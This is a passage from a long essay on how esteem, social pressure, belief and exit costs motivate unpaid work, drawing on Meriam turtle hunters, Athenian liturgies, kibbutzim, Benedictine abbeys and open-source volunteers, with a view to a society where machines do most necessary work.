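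Successful hunters seem to benefit from hunting. They had 2.3 children on average, compared with 1.3 for other men. In 17 pairs of brothers of similar age, the hunters averaged 3.1 children and their brothers 1.2, so family background probably doesn't explain the gap. Better health might explain it, since it could help a man both to hunt and to find a partner. Smith and colleagues couldn't run an experiment to rule this out. They also couldn't establish that the Meriam judge men by their hunting. Women didn't mention hunting when asked what they looked for in a partner, and 12 of 13 said an ideal husband was kind or hard-working.

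During the nesting season, men, women and children also collect turtles that have crawled onto the beach. This provides far more turtle to more people than hunting does, but nobody becomes famous for it. When the researchers asked people to name the three best collectors, they couldn't, because "everyone is good if they work hard". The same was true of gathering shellfish.

The Meriam give fame for tasks that distinguish the best performers, and the most useful tasks may not do that, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that esteem will replace wages. *The hunting handicap* (Bliege Bird, Smith and Bird, 2001) concludes that relatively inefficient hunting can persist because it is a reliable signal. Sitting with a sick person is more like collecting turtles, because most people can do it well if they are patient, so it rarely brings anyone fame.

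The Meriam's recent history also comes close to a test of what people do once they no longer need to produce food. They lived mainly by gardening and fishing until about 1975, when Australia made welfare payments available to all its Indigenous people. Gardening has since almost died out because people can buy starchy food at the store. They still hunt turtles, possibly for esteem, but they also still gather shellfish, which brings no fame. Both practices may have survived simply because people like fresh seafood.

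### Groups that mock their best hunters

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari Desert treat success differently. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), the anthropologist Richard Lee described buying them an enormous ox for a Christmas feast. For days, people told him that it was a bag of bones and that they would go home hungry. When they cut it open, it was thick with fat, and they laughed at him. They explained that they insult every hunter's meat this way. A young man who kills a lot of game may start to think of himself as a chief, they said, and they want to cool his heart before his pride leads him to kill somebody.

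They also spread the credit for a kill. The meat belongs to the owner of the arrow that first hit the animal, and since hunters often use each other's arrows, the owner may have stayed at home.

Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that equality of this kind takes constant work. In many small societies, the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries to dominate it. People begin with criticism and ridicule, then stop obeying him, and in extreme cases expel or kill him. The group uses shame against people who rise too high, as it would against someone who shirks.

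Some sharing brings the giver little credit because the recipient asked for it. Nicolas Peterson, who studied Aboriginal communities in Australia, called this demand sharing in a 1993 article. Refusing a request for food or goods is difficult, so people who want to keep something do better to hide it.

Anthropologists disagree about why hunters share: to win status, to get gifts in return, or because others press them to, which is called demand sharing. On Mer, the evidence favours status. A hunter can't choose who eats at a feast, and the researchers found no sign that people repaid hunters with food. Islanders were no more likely to name hunters than other men as valuable allies. Pressure is an unlikely motive for men who go looking for chances to give away a whole catch. But when turtles are easy to find and families catch them to eat at home, the way they share with neighbours does fit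 demand sharing.

Return gifts seem to matter more elsewhere. Michael Gurven and colleagues (2000) found that among the Ache of Paraguay, people who had produced and shared more than average received more food when they were ill or injured. The extra food could be repayment or indirect reciprocity towards people with good reputations.

In a world without effective wages, how much people produce depends partly on what they expect to happen to their surplus. Someone who expects it to bring status has a reason to catch more turtles, while someone who expects neighbours to ask for it has a reason to catch fewer. Mockery also removes much of the reward for success. Ju/'hoansi hunters kept hunting despite being mocked, but they needed the meat.

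### When honour has a law behind it

In classical Athens, rich citizens competed for rank through duties called liturgies, in which they used their own money to fund some of the city's warships and festivals. A trierarch maintained a warship for a year and usually commanded it. A choregos paid for a chorus to compete at a festival, for example in a tragedy, and could put up a monument if it won.

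Honour was a large part of the reward. One defendant, whose speech survives among the works of Lysias, told the jury that the law had required less than a quarter of what he had spent on liturgies. He had good reason to exaggerate, since he was on trial for bribery and wanted the jurors' gratitude. That such a boast could help in court suggests that people did spend more than the law required, and that doing so could bring practical benefits as well as admiration.

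But a rich man could not simply decline a liturgy. Officials could assign him one, and if he thought a richer man had escaped, he could challenge that man to take over the duty or exchange estates with him. If the other man refused both, a court decided who should pay. Some rich men hid their property, and others hired contractors to run their ships.

*The Athenian Trierarchy* (Kaiser, 2007) treats the trierarchy as a game in which players have different information. Like Bénabou and Tirole's model, the game has more than one stable outcome, and citizens may volunteer for the duty or avoid it.

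In the fourth century BCE, an Athenian reform spread the cost of the fleet over groups drawn from the 1,200 richest men. Paying for a ship became more like paying a tax and brought less honour. The burden was fairer, but it was harder to see who had been generous.

The Athenian liturgies show that honour and compulsion can work together. The law set a minimum, and rivalry encouraged people to exceed it. Because Athens never relied on honour alone, the liturgies are not evidence that honour would have been enough without compulsion.

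### What people with leisure compete for

In the 2026 essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier accepts that relationships may become what matters most once machines do the necessary work, but finds the prospect alarming. Collier argues that when people's standing depends on belonging to a group, they spend their time policing each other and excluding outsiders.

Collier's first example is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, as the duc de Saint-Simon described it in his memoirs. Saint-Simon spent much of his life disputing which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. People went to the theatre to see who else was there and to judge their allegiances by their clothes. In the contest model, this effort produces nothing for anyone else.

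The second example comes from Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), a study of wealthy women in a Midwestern city. Only one had a job. The others spent much of their time volunteering on the boards of hospitals, the opera and the symphony, mostly raising money. About a third disliked this work but did it because they thought it socially necessary. One said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Many didn't want the paid managers, or the people the charities served, to have too much influence.

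These women come closest in the essay to a workforce motivated by esteem and duty. They needed no wage, and expectations alone were enough to keep them doing unpaid work for years, including some who disliked it. But they worked in boardrooms, among people like themselves, and Collier notes that none of the work involved picking up rubbish or serving soup. It may have been more useful than the volunteers thought, since a hospital can spend the money they raise whatever their motives.

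Collier's third case is Boston's West End, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958 among working-class Italian Americans. In *The Urban Villagers* (1962), Gans described men who worked just enough to support evenings of talk and gossip with relatives and old friends. People won respect by being loyal to this circle and good at conversation. Boys who did well at school could expect to be bullied. One family that moved to a better-off town said friends had stopped visiting because "they think we're rich".

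Keeping everyone equal in status hurt the West Enders badly when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood. They repeatedly failed to organise against the plan, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead, and the city tore the neighbourhood down.

### Was leisure the cause?

Three vivid cases can't establish a rule, especially when the person making the argument chose them. Many gentlemen with private incomes did serious science in nineteenth-century Britain. Charles Darwin, for example, never needed a salary and spent eight years studying barnacles. A fair test would look at a broad range of people who didn't need to work and count how many spent their time competing for rank. Collier names one missing group, male citizens of the Gulf states, and is still looking for good ethnographic studies of them.

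Selection also affects the evidence within each case. Saint-Simon was a disappointed man with grudges, though Collier finds much the same gossip and manoeuvring in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was neither dull nor a snob. West Enders who wanted office jobs and a house in the suburbs had already left by the time Gans arrived, so those who remained were likely to value belonging more than most people do.

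Each case has causes besides leisure. At Versailles, Louis XIV controlled the best pensions and posts, so courtiers had to compete for his attention. He would dismiss a noble who stayed away as a man he never saw. Collier acknowledges that the courtiers also inherited centuries of feudal custom. The women Ostrander studied grew up in a class that didn't expect wives to have careers, which closed off another way to earn respect. The West Enders weren't a leisured class. Gans thought that their reliance on relatives was mostly a sensible response to poverty, exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians, and it was weakening as conditions improved.

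People in the West End policed each other despite having little leisure, so free time can't fully explain the behaviour. In all three groups, people got their standing more from birth or loyalty than from achievement. Collier's argument holds up better as a warning about status gained in that way. Jobs let people earn respect from strangers for what they do, and Collier has good evidence that people value this. In the late 1930s, a government project recorded the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans. A 2025 analysis of these found that work featured as prominently as family and community, and that people valued doing a job well and being recognised for it by bosses and colleagues.

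People can earn respect for their skill without a wage or an employer, as Meriam hunters do. A community could probably give the same kind of respect to people who inspect AI systems or sit on juries, as long as it didn't reserve those roles for high-status families.

### Would more hierarchies help?

If a single status hierarchy makes most people losers, a society could have many hierarchies instead. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls suggested that people mostly compare themselves with others in their own associations, so inequality is less painful in a society with many associations. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's self-esteem will differ least when they don't agree on which abilities matter.

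Suppose a person has a one-in-ten chance of ranking in the top tenth at any activity, and that doing well at one has no bearing on the others. The chance of being in the top tenth somewhere is then

1 − 0.9^k

where k is the number of activities. It is 10% with one activity, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

Having many groups lets more people rank near the top only if people belong to several. If a town splits into ten clubs and everyone joins just one, only a tenth of the people can be in the top tenth of their club. Talents also have to be unrelated. If charm helps in every club, or if an early reputation in one helps in the others, the same few people will do well everywhere. The groups also need different standards. The West End had many circles of friends, but they all prized loyalty and disapproved of ambition, so a bookish boy gained nothing by changing circles.

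Splitting a contest into smaller ones doesn't save much effort either. By the contest formula, 100 people competing for a single prize worth 1,000 put in effort worth 990 in total. If they form ten groups of ten, each with a prize worth 100, the total is still 900. Even with fifty pairs, each competing for a prize worth 20, it is 500.

Somebody also has to come last in every group. Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that firms deal with this through pay. The best workers accept pay worth less than they produce because they enjoy ranking high, and the least productive are paid more than they produce to compensate them for ranking low. Where pay doesn't matter, those at the bottom may leave. The next-lowest members then find themselves last and may leave too, unless they enjoy the other members' company or care about the task.

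More status hierarchies would make people freer, but they would also weaken the incentive to do necessary work, because someone who gets all the admiration they want at a chess club has less reason to take a turn caring for the sick.

### The five questions

| Case | What is at stake? | Can people leave? | Can they go unobserved? | Can they contest the verdict? | Are there other sources of esteem? |
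|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meriam turtle hunting | Respect, a voice at meetings, perhaps marriage | Yes, most men skip the long hunts | Partly, but gossip spreads results | Informally | Yes, such as dancing and fishing |
| Athenian liturgies | Part of a fortune | Not if they are rich enough | Only by hiding wealth | Yes, in court | Yes, such as war and politics |
| Versailles | Pensions, posts and royal favour | Yes, but they lose favour | Hardly | Sometimes, in court or through the king | Few that courtiers respected |
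| Ostrander's volunteers | Their place in a small circle | With difficulty | Hardly | Informally | Few outside the circle |
| Boston's West End | Family ties and friendships | Yes, but they lose friends | Hardly | Informally | Few, since ambition counted against people |

Athens was the most openly coercive of these, because a court could make a man pay, but it was also the only one with a regular procedure for shifting the duty to someone better able to bear it. A young man in the West End who wanted an office job broke no law and risked no property, but he could lose most of the people he knew and had nobody to appeal to.

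It was harder to opt out of moka than of turtle hunting. A Melpa man who gave nothing became a "rubbish man" among the people he had grown up with, and moving away meant leaving his clan's land.

Meriam hunting is the most favourable of these examples of competition for rank. In a year's sample, only 15 of the 97 men aged 16 to 50 went on the long-distance hunts. The others could stay at home because the feast didn't depend on them and also included fish, pork, rice and meat from the store. People who leave a sick neighbour or an unchecked water supply to somebody else can't count on a similar backup.

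## Equal income and mutual watching in kibbutzim and monasteries

Kibbutzim and Benedictine monasteries provide the longest records of people doing necessary work without individual pay. Their members grew food, cooked, cleaned and nursed the sick, in some abbeys for many centuries. A Meriam feast could go ahead without turtle hunters, but on a kibbutz somebody had to milk the cows every morning, and whoever did it earned no more than anyone else.

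The first kibbutz, Degania, dates from 1910. In a traditional kibbutz, members owned everything in common, ate together in a dining hall and had an equal claim on what the kibbutz produced, whatever job they did.

### Why equal sharing ought to fail

*Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* (Abramitzky, 2011) describes three problems that should have ruined these communities. Members have little reason to work hard, because they share what they produce with everyone else. Able members have a reason to leave, because they can earn more elsewhere. People who would earn below the average elsewhere have a reason to join.

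In theory, equal income makes the temptation to shirk very strong. Kibbutzim range from fewer than 100 members to just over 1,000, with an average of about 440. In a kibbutz of average size, a member who works harder and picks an extra 440 shekels' worth of oranges gets one shekel of it.

Equal sharing also protected people against bad luck. In the early days, malaria and other illnesses could keep up to half the workers in bed on a given day. The founders were mostly young and didn't know which of them would fall ill or turn out to be unusually productive, so each had good reason to promise to share everything. Stanford Magazine's *Puzzling Over the Kibbutz Conundrum* (2012) describes Abramitzky's grandmother, a seamstress whose husband died in the army and left her with two children. The kibbutz supported her for the rest of her life, with nursing care day and night at the end.

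### How members discouraged shirking

Kibbutzim relied mainly on social pressure and arranged daily life in ways that made it effective. They rarely fined or expelled anyone. Expelling a shirker would often have meant expelling a whole family, and if members could easily vote each other out, nobody could have counted on the kibbutz in old age.

Much of the work on a kibbutz was easy to see. In an orange grove, each picker could count the bags the others filled, and everybody knew who was working in the kitchen. Members lived next to the people they worked with, sent their children to the same schools and ate in the same hall, so gossip reached nearly everyone. In models of reputation, people gain from helping only if gossip spreads this widely.

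A veteran of Degania described a member who didn't do his share. Nobody said anything to him, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening was so bad that he left the next morning. This is the kind of punishment Brennan and Pettit had in mind, since it took almost no effort from anyone. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that people wouldn't sit next to a shirker and could make his life miserable enough that he would do better to work hard or leave.

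Kibbutzim also used honour, rotating the posts of secretary, treasurer and farm manager among the members regarded as the biggest contributors. Rotation shared out the prestige, but only among a few people. If three posts changed hands every three years, at most 30 of 440 members could hold one over three decades. Everyone faced the other members in the dining hall three times a day, so most probably feared being thought badly of more often than they hoped for honour.

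Members could lose more than esteem, because the member who organised the work could assign them to less desirable jobs. Mutual watching did not stop every kind of free riding. *Review of "The Mystery of the Kibbutz"* (Braude, 2019), which discusses Abramitzky's later book, mentions members who overused the communal laundry. Other members would be less likely to notice this than an absence from the orchard.

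### Why watching secures hours better than quality

Kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis, both in cities and in other rural areas, in each of the censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995. Abramitzky made this comparison among people aged 25 to 64 who did some work. If equal sharing had made kibbutz members idle, they should have worked fewer hours.

Part of this difference may come from what counts as work. Cooking in the communal kitchen or looking after children in the children's house was a job for a kibbutz member, but a question about working hours would not count the same tasks done by a city parent at home. The censuses are therefore good evidence that equal pay did not cause mass idleness, but weaker evidence that kibbutz members worked harder than other people.

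By 2003 and 2005, when researchers surveyed kibbutz members, many kibbutzim had moved away from equal sharing. Members rated the work ethic in their own kibbutz from 1 to 4. Ratings were lower in kibbutzim that shared more fully, even among those of similar wealth, though they did not fall steadily with each step towards equality. But members of the more equal kibbutzim reported a better social atmosphere and better cultural activities.

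These ratings show what members thought of each other, which may differ from how well they worked. In a fully equal kibbutz, a lazy neighbour lowers everyone's income, so people have more reason to notice and resent laziness. Earlier case studies found that kibbutz members were more motivated at work than other Israelis.

Abramitzky suggests that pressure secured hours better than quality because hours are easier to see. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. A member who cares only about his standing will make an effort if

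chance that others notice its absence × reputational weight > burden of the effort

Suppose an orange picker would lose 10 units if he got a reputation for shirking, and that getting up for work and picking carefully are each a burden of 4. He makes either effort only if others have more than a 40% chance of noticing when he doesn't. If he stays in bed, the chance might be 90%, so he expects to lose 9 and gets up. If he picks carelessly and bruises the fruit, the chance might be 20%, so he expects to lose only 2 and doesn't take care.

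The same difficulty would arise with much of the work that machines might leave to people. Neighbours can see that a carer spent the night at a sick man's house, or that someone sat in front of the water system's monitoring screen all evening, but they can't see whether the carer was patient or the person at the screen was concentrating. Watching could ensure good work only if the results soon became visible, as when a later inspection finds faults that the first inspector missed.

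### How kibbutzim kept able members and chose new ones

Social pressure has little effect on someone who plans to move to Tel Aviv and make new friends there, so kibbutzim needed another way to keep their most productive members.

Their property rules had this effect, whatever else the founders intended. Members handed over everything they owned and earned. They did not own their houses, and for a long time they did not use cash, so they could not save. Anyone who left received only a modest sum and lost the use of the swimming pool, tennis courts and cultural centre. Children born on a kibbutz had no property to hand over, but they could not inherit any from their parents either.

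Kibbutzim also limited what members could do elsewhere. For many years they discouraged young people from earning the national high school diploma and did not allow them to go to university. By the 1970s, members could study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been just as useful to them in a city.

An able member gains by leaving if, each year,

outside wage − equal share > value of the property lost + value of the company and ideals lost

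Suppose a kibbutz member receives an equal share of 100 a year and could earn 150 outside. The kibbutz's property is worth 30 a year to her, and its company and ideals are worth 25. She would gain 50 by leaving but lose 55, so she stays. If the outside wage for her skills rises to 180, she would gain 80, so she leaves. She also leaves if the outside wage stays at 150 but the kibbutz falls into debt, reducing her share to 85 and the property's worth to her to 10. She would then gain 65 and lose 35.

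Kibbutzim borrowed heavily in the early 1980s, and when the government raised interest rates to stop inflation, many could not repay their debts. In the 1990s, a high-tech boom raised the wages that skilled members could earn in the cities. Abramitzky followed 1,577 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983 and found that 343 of them, or 22%, had left by 1995. Educated and skilled members were the most likely to leave. Even so, kibbutzim lost a smaller share of their residents to the cities than other rural areas did.

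Kibbutzim tried to keep out less able applicants by making newcomers live there for a year or two before members voted on them. From the mid-1980s, a central organisation also turned away people with especially little education or skill. This screening did not entirely succeed, because people who joined between 1983 and 1995 had earned about 20% less before joining than people who stayed outside, though they were no less educated. This finding rests on only 90 people, and Braude warns against generalising from those years to the movement's whole history.

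### What happened when kibbutzim brought back pay

Most kibbutzim gave up equal incomes starting in the late 1990s. Under the most common arrangement, members earn roughly the market wage for their job and contribute part of it to a common pool that supports anyone in need. In 2004, about 15% of kibbutzim still had full equal sharing. *Capitalism with Compassion* (Abramitzky, Lavy and colleagues, 2021) reports a share of about 20% in March 2021. The difference probably reflects different ways of counting rather than a return to equality.

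Abramitzky and colleagues studied the change to market wages using yearly surveys of kibbutz members, with about 12,500 responses from about 200 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2007. Because kibbutzim introduced market wages in different years, they could compare members whose kibbutz had already changed with members whose kibbutz had not yet changed.

Before the reforms, members had begun to complain about shirkers, and one called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites". Afterwards, members reported a better work ethic and a higher standard of living. Their support for unequal wages rose, and their support for common ownership fell. But they also became more willing to support weaker members, which suggests that they had objected to shirking rather than to helping people who couldn't work. Older and less educated members, who stood to lose from market wages, changed their views in the same way.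 *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior and Free Market Norms* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, reports the same main results.

The comparison is reasonably convincing, because members of kibbutzim that reformed early and late had similar attitudes beforehand. But poorer kibbutzim were more likely to reform, and recovery from the debt crisis could have improved morale at about the same time. After 1998 the survey also moved online and began to rely mostly on people who chose to answer. Members again reported their own work ethic, and people who have just voted for a difficult change have a reason to think it worked.

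If pay did improve the work ethic in the kibbutzim, social pressure alone had not been enough to get members to work as hard as they could. A society in which wages no longer motivated people could not use pay to fix this, as the kibbutzim did. But it would have less trouble keeping able people, because able members left the kibbutzim mainly for higher wages.

### Rank, pride and punishment in the Rule of Benedict

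Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule for monks in Italy in the sixth century, and Benedictine abbeys still follow it. Monks own nothing, "neither book nor tablet nor pen", and receive what they need from the abbot. They take turns in the kitchen unless they are sick or have a more important duty. Benedict puts the care of sick brothers before everything else.

He also prevents most competition for rank. A monk's rank depends mainly on when he entered the monastery, so someone who arrived at the second hour of the day ranks below someone who arrived at the first, whatever their ages or positions in the outside world. A priest is also ranked by when he entered, except when he serves at the altar. Rank decides the order in which monks receive communion and stand in the choir. The abbot can move a monk up for merit, but otherwise monks can't gain rank by outdoing one another.

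In chapter 57, *The Craftsmen of the Monastery*, of his Rule, Benedict writes that if a craftsman becomes proud because he thinks his skill benefits the monastery, the abbot must take him away from his craft until he has humbled himself. Benedict would rather lose the man's work than let him take credit for it. Ju/'hoansi hunters mock a successful hunter to keep him from becoming proud, but they let him go on hunting.

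A monk therefore had little chance of winning honour, but he could easily be shamed. Anyone who came late to the night prayers had to stand in the last place or apart from the others, where everyone could see him. Benedict wrote that he wanted latecomers to feel ashamed and change. He decided against leaving them outside because he thought some would go back to bed.

More serious penalties come in steps, which Benedict sets out starting in chapter 23, *Excommunication for Faults*. Senior monks warn a disobedient brother twice in private. If he doesn't improve, they rebuke him in front of everyone. After that he eats alone, later than the others, and may not lead a psalm. For a grave fault he is also shut out of the chapel, works alone and has nobody to talk to. If this fails, the abbot has him beaten, then asks the whole community to pray for him, and expels him only if that fails too.

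Benedict required the other monks to help enforce an exclusion. A monk who spoke to an excluded brother without the abbot's permission was to receive the same punishment. But most of this shaming was meant to bring people back in. The abbot had to secretly send wise older monks to comfort the excluded man so that he wasn't overwhelmed by sorrow. Even a brother who had left through his own fault could return up to three times if he accepted the lowest place.

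Religious belief extended watching to work and attitudes that other members could not see. Benedict tells the monk to remember that God sees him everywhere and that angels report what he does day and night. He adds that God also sees inward grumbling and does not reward obedience given with it. A monk who believes this is certain that God will notice careless or resentful work, even when he is alone. That would close the gap between hours worked and quality of work, but a community cannot get the same effect from people who don't share the belief.

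### What the survival of abbeys proves

*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) collected the histories of all 133 known Benedictine abbeys for men in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. These had lasted 604 years on average. The study then excluded the years before 1000, when the order was still taking shape, and periods of temporary closure. It also counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

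| What became of them | Share | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by outside events, such as the Reformation or seizure by the state | 53% | 568 years |
| Still open | 17% | |
| Closed through mismanagement, including indiscipline, debt or lack of recruits | 13% | 387 years |
| Closed through failures of control, including takeovers | 7% | 313 years |
| Became a collegiate church, where members could own property | 6% | 325 years |
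| Closed voluntarily | 4% | 540 years |

Rost and colleagues conclude that at most 26% of the foundations failed because of how they were run. They credit the abbeys' internal controls, including careful selection, shared values and the monks' right to elect their abbot and vote on important business.

The 26% figure somewhat understates how often abbeys failed, because its denominator includes abbeys that are still open and may yet fail. Among those that have closed, the share is about a third. Abbeys closed by a king or a Protestant city might also have failed later if they had stayed open. Rost and colleagues add that an abbey's wealth or bad reputation may have helped provoke its closure from outside, so some of the 53% closed that way may belong partly with the failures.

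An abbey could also last for centuries without much work from its monks. *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) describes the Swiss abbey of Engelberg, founded in 1120, whose income came mainly from rents and payments for pastoral care. Until the French Revolution, its abbot also ruled the surrounding valley. In 1488 the people of the valley rebelled against the abbey, which was deep in debt under an abbot whom chroniclers called lazy.

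Benedict seems to have expected other people to do much of the farm work, since he tells monks not to be sad if poverty forces them to gather the harvest themselves. The Cistercians, who broke away in 1098 to follow the Rule more strictly, gave much of the field work on their estates to lay brothers, who had no vote in electing the abbot. Much of the hardest work therefore fell to the people with the least standing, and this precedent gives little reason to hope that those who do necessary tasks will be honoured for it.

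Engelberg provides some evidence that monks could restrain their leaders. Inauen and colleagues classified its abbots as good or poor by the words chroniclers used about them. Good abbots held office for 19.4 years on average and poor ones for 7.5. Of the good abbots, 11% took office without a free election, compared with 67% of the poor ones. The judgements may be partly circular, since chroniclers were likely to criticise an abbot who had been forced out after a few years. But the pattern fits the idea that people who have lived with a man for years know more about him than an outsider who appoints him.

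### Wealth, belief and costly demands

In *From Asceticism to Administration of Wealth* (1987), Alfred Kieser argued that medieval monks became wealthy because they worked regularly, organised their labour well and consumed little. Wealth then gave them estates to administer and comforts to enjoy, and the discipline that had made them rich often weakened. Reformers founded stricter houses, and many of these grew rich in turn. In *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (2014), Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues draw on Kieser's work and describe this wealth as an important reason the orders developed elaborate systems of control.

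A society made rich by machines might face a similar problem, since people find it harder to accept a strict routine when nothing seems to depend on it. However, abbeys were rich in a poor world, so they attracted people who wanted comfort and nobles who wanted posts for their relatives. If everyone were comfortable, nobody would need to enter a monastery for comfort.

Hardship might protect commitment if comfort weakens it. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using records of 83 communes founded in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the demands each commune made of its members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes demanded more than secular ones. The religious communes that demanded more also lasted longer than other religious communes, but demanding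 more made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

Sosis and Bressler explain the religious result as costly signalling, a theory others apply to Meriam turtle hunting. Free riders are unlikely to accept a lifetime without meat, wine or marriage, so strict rules keep them out. Benedict used a similar test for newcomers. A man had to keep knocking at the gate for four or five days while the monks treated him badly, then spend a year as a novice, during which he heard the whole Rule read aloud three times.

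The difference between religious and secular communes suggests that hardship alone isn't enough to make a commune last. Members may have to see a point in it, and a ban on coffee is easier to accept as a divine command than as a committee's decision. Causation could also run the other way, because a commune that lasts longer has more time to add rules and to leave records of them. But if the result is right, a secular town could not expect to get more from its volunteers just by making their lives harder.

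### What esteem did, and what other forces did

Kibbutzim and monasteries both used esteem as an incentive, but always together with belief, selection and rules that made it hard to leave. A few comparisons help separate the effects of each.

Belief affected whether kibbutzim kept equal incomes. Kibbutzim in Kibbutz Artzi, the more socialist of the two main federations, were almost 20 percentage points more likely to do so than those in the other. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), Abramitzky also found that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more equality, because their members had more to lose by leaving. Smaller kibbutzim were no more likely to keep equal sharing, although social pressure should be stronger in a small group. Abramitzky infers that all kibbutzim were small enough for this pressure to work, which is plausible but difficult to test without a much larger kibbutz.

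Religious belief may restrain people even when nobody is watching. In an experiment published in 2003, Richard Sosis and Bradley Ruffle paired members of the same kibbutz without telling them who their partner was. Each could take money from a shared envelope, and whatever the pair left grew by half and was split equally between them. On religious kibbutzim, men who attended communal prayers every day took less than men who attended less often. The choices were anonymous, so these men weren't taking less to impress their partners. They may have been more devout or generous to begin with.

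The strongest evidence for social pressure is that kibbutz members kept working long hours as their belief in the movement's ideals weakened. Each generation was less committed than the one before, partly because its members had grown up on a kibbutz instead of choosing to join one. Yet kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israelis in both 1961 and 1995. Habit and pride in one's work could explain some of this, but it is hard to explain without pressure from neighbours. That pressure apparently kept people coming to work, but it did less for the quality of their work and could not stop the most able members from leaving.

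For decades, other Israelis also admired kibbutz members as pioneers who settled and defended the land, and the state gave them substantial material support. Both the admiration and the support declined, particularly after a right-wing government took office in 1977. The historian Henry Near thought that without backing from the Zionist movement and the state, kibbutzim might have remained a handful of eccentric communities. Other scholars dispute how much this support mattered. Still, people who do unpaid work for their country's admiration may lose motivation if that admiration fades.

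Esteem can also lead people away from work that others need. Braude compares kibbutzim with Israel's ultra-Orthodox communities, which exert just as much social pressure and discourage people from leaving just as strongly. The prevailing ideology in the ultra-Orthodox communities encourages men to prefer religious study to paid work, and status does not necessarily depend on income. If these communities admired nursing as much as scholarship, they would presumably produce many nurses.

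### What members lost by leaving, and what others could see

| Question | Traditional kibbutz | Abbey under the original Rule | Benedictine abbey today |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Company, standing and the better jobs | Company, meals, beatings, a place in the monastery and, for believers, salvation | Company, standing and a home for life |
| Can people leave? | Yes, but without their house or savings | Not lawfully after the final vows | Yes, after years without property |
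| Can they go unobserved? | Hardly | Hardly, and never by God | Partly |
| Can they contest the verdict? | Informally and at members' meetings | They can explain themselves to the abbot, then must obey | Yes, through church courts and outside inspectors |
| Are there other sources of esteem? | Some, such as the army and jobs outside | Almost none | Some, such as teaching and scholarship |

A kibbutz member could lawfully leave at any time, but a monk who had taken his final vows could not. Benedict has the monastery keep a monk's old clothes so that it can send him away in them if he ever leaves. In medieval England, the crown could order the arrest of a runaway monk. Today the state lets monks leave, and they have more than four years to change their minds before taking final vows.

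The legal difference is large, but a kibbutz member in late middle age might not have felt very free. She had no savings and no house, and if she had spent thirty years in the cowshed, she had few skills that a city employer would pay for. Her neighbours' disapproval mattered more because she could not afford to leave. A guaranteed income she could take anywhere would have changed this and also made it harder for the kibbutz to keep her.

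Abramitzky regards the loss of privacy as one of the sacrifices equal sharing requires, and one that most people would refuse to make. People watched each other at work, at meals and at home. In monasteries, the abbot controlled the monks' letters and searched their beds for private possessions. Benedict allowed a monk to confess a fault hidden in his soul to the abbot or a senior monk who would not make it public, but anyone who broke a tool had to admit it before the whole community.

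A community that watches its members closely can still hide things from everyone else. Benedict forbids monks to defend one another or to talk about what they have seen outside. Inauen and colleagues list gossip, power games, groupthink and the abuse of authority among the dangers of monastic life. Reports of sexual abuse and violence in Catholic institutions, including some run by religious orders, shocked Germany in 2010. In a 2014 study, Inauen and colleagues examined 96 religious communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, all of which outside inspectors from their order visit regularly. Communities where the inspectors concentrated on finances were more likely to have had scandals than those where they also examined daily life and relationships. The researchers could not establish what caused the abuse. But monks who depend on their superiors' good opinion have strong reasons to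 keep quiet, so they need someone outside the community they can complain to.

Children had the least choice. Benedict allowed parents to give a young son to a monastery, but they had to swear never to give him any property, in case it tempted him to leave. Children born on a kibbutz could leave when they grew up, and military service at 18 showed them how other people lived. But they had no inheritance, and for many years they could not get a university education without leaving. To make staying a real choice, a community would have to give its children some money and an education they could use elsewhere, which would make it harder to keep the most able of them.

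## Working for credit in open source and Wikipedia

A kibbutz member who left gave up a house and had no savings, but a volunteer programmer can simply stop working on a project. Volunteers have written a good deal of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Nearly all of Wikipedia's editors are unpaid too. Both are public goods, and strangers have maintained them for more than twenty years with almost no power to stop anyone from leaving.

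### How contributors earn credit

Most open-source projects use a program called Git, which stores every change with its author's name and the date, so anyone can look up who last edited a particular line. Programmers can also read each other's work and judge how good it is, whereas kibbutz members could see who turned up to pick oranges but not who picked them carefully.

A newcomer usually can't change a project directly. She copies the code, changes the copy and sends the project a pull request, which is a proposed change with an explanation. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and may ask for revisions before accepting or rejecting it. People whose changes are consistently good may eventually get the right to accept changes themselves. In Apache Software Foundation projects, for example, a contributor can become a "committer", who may change the code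 directly, and later join the committee that runs the project.

Newcomers to Wikipedia can edit most articles immediately, and other editors undo the bad changes. Editors still gain rights with experience. On the English-language site, only people with at least 500 edits and an account at least a month old can edit some of the most disputed articles, and editors choose administrators who can block others. Most editors use pseudonyms, so they earn esteem under an invented name.

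Good work brings power as well as esteem, so people have a reason to fake a good record. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems depend on, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, that person slipped in code that could have let an intruder take over other people's computers. An engineer found it in March after noticing that logins were slightly slow.

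### A gift culture or a long job application?

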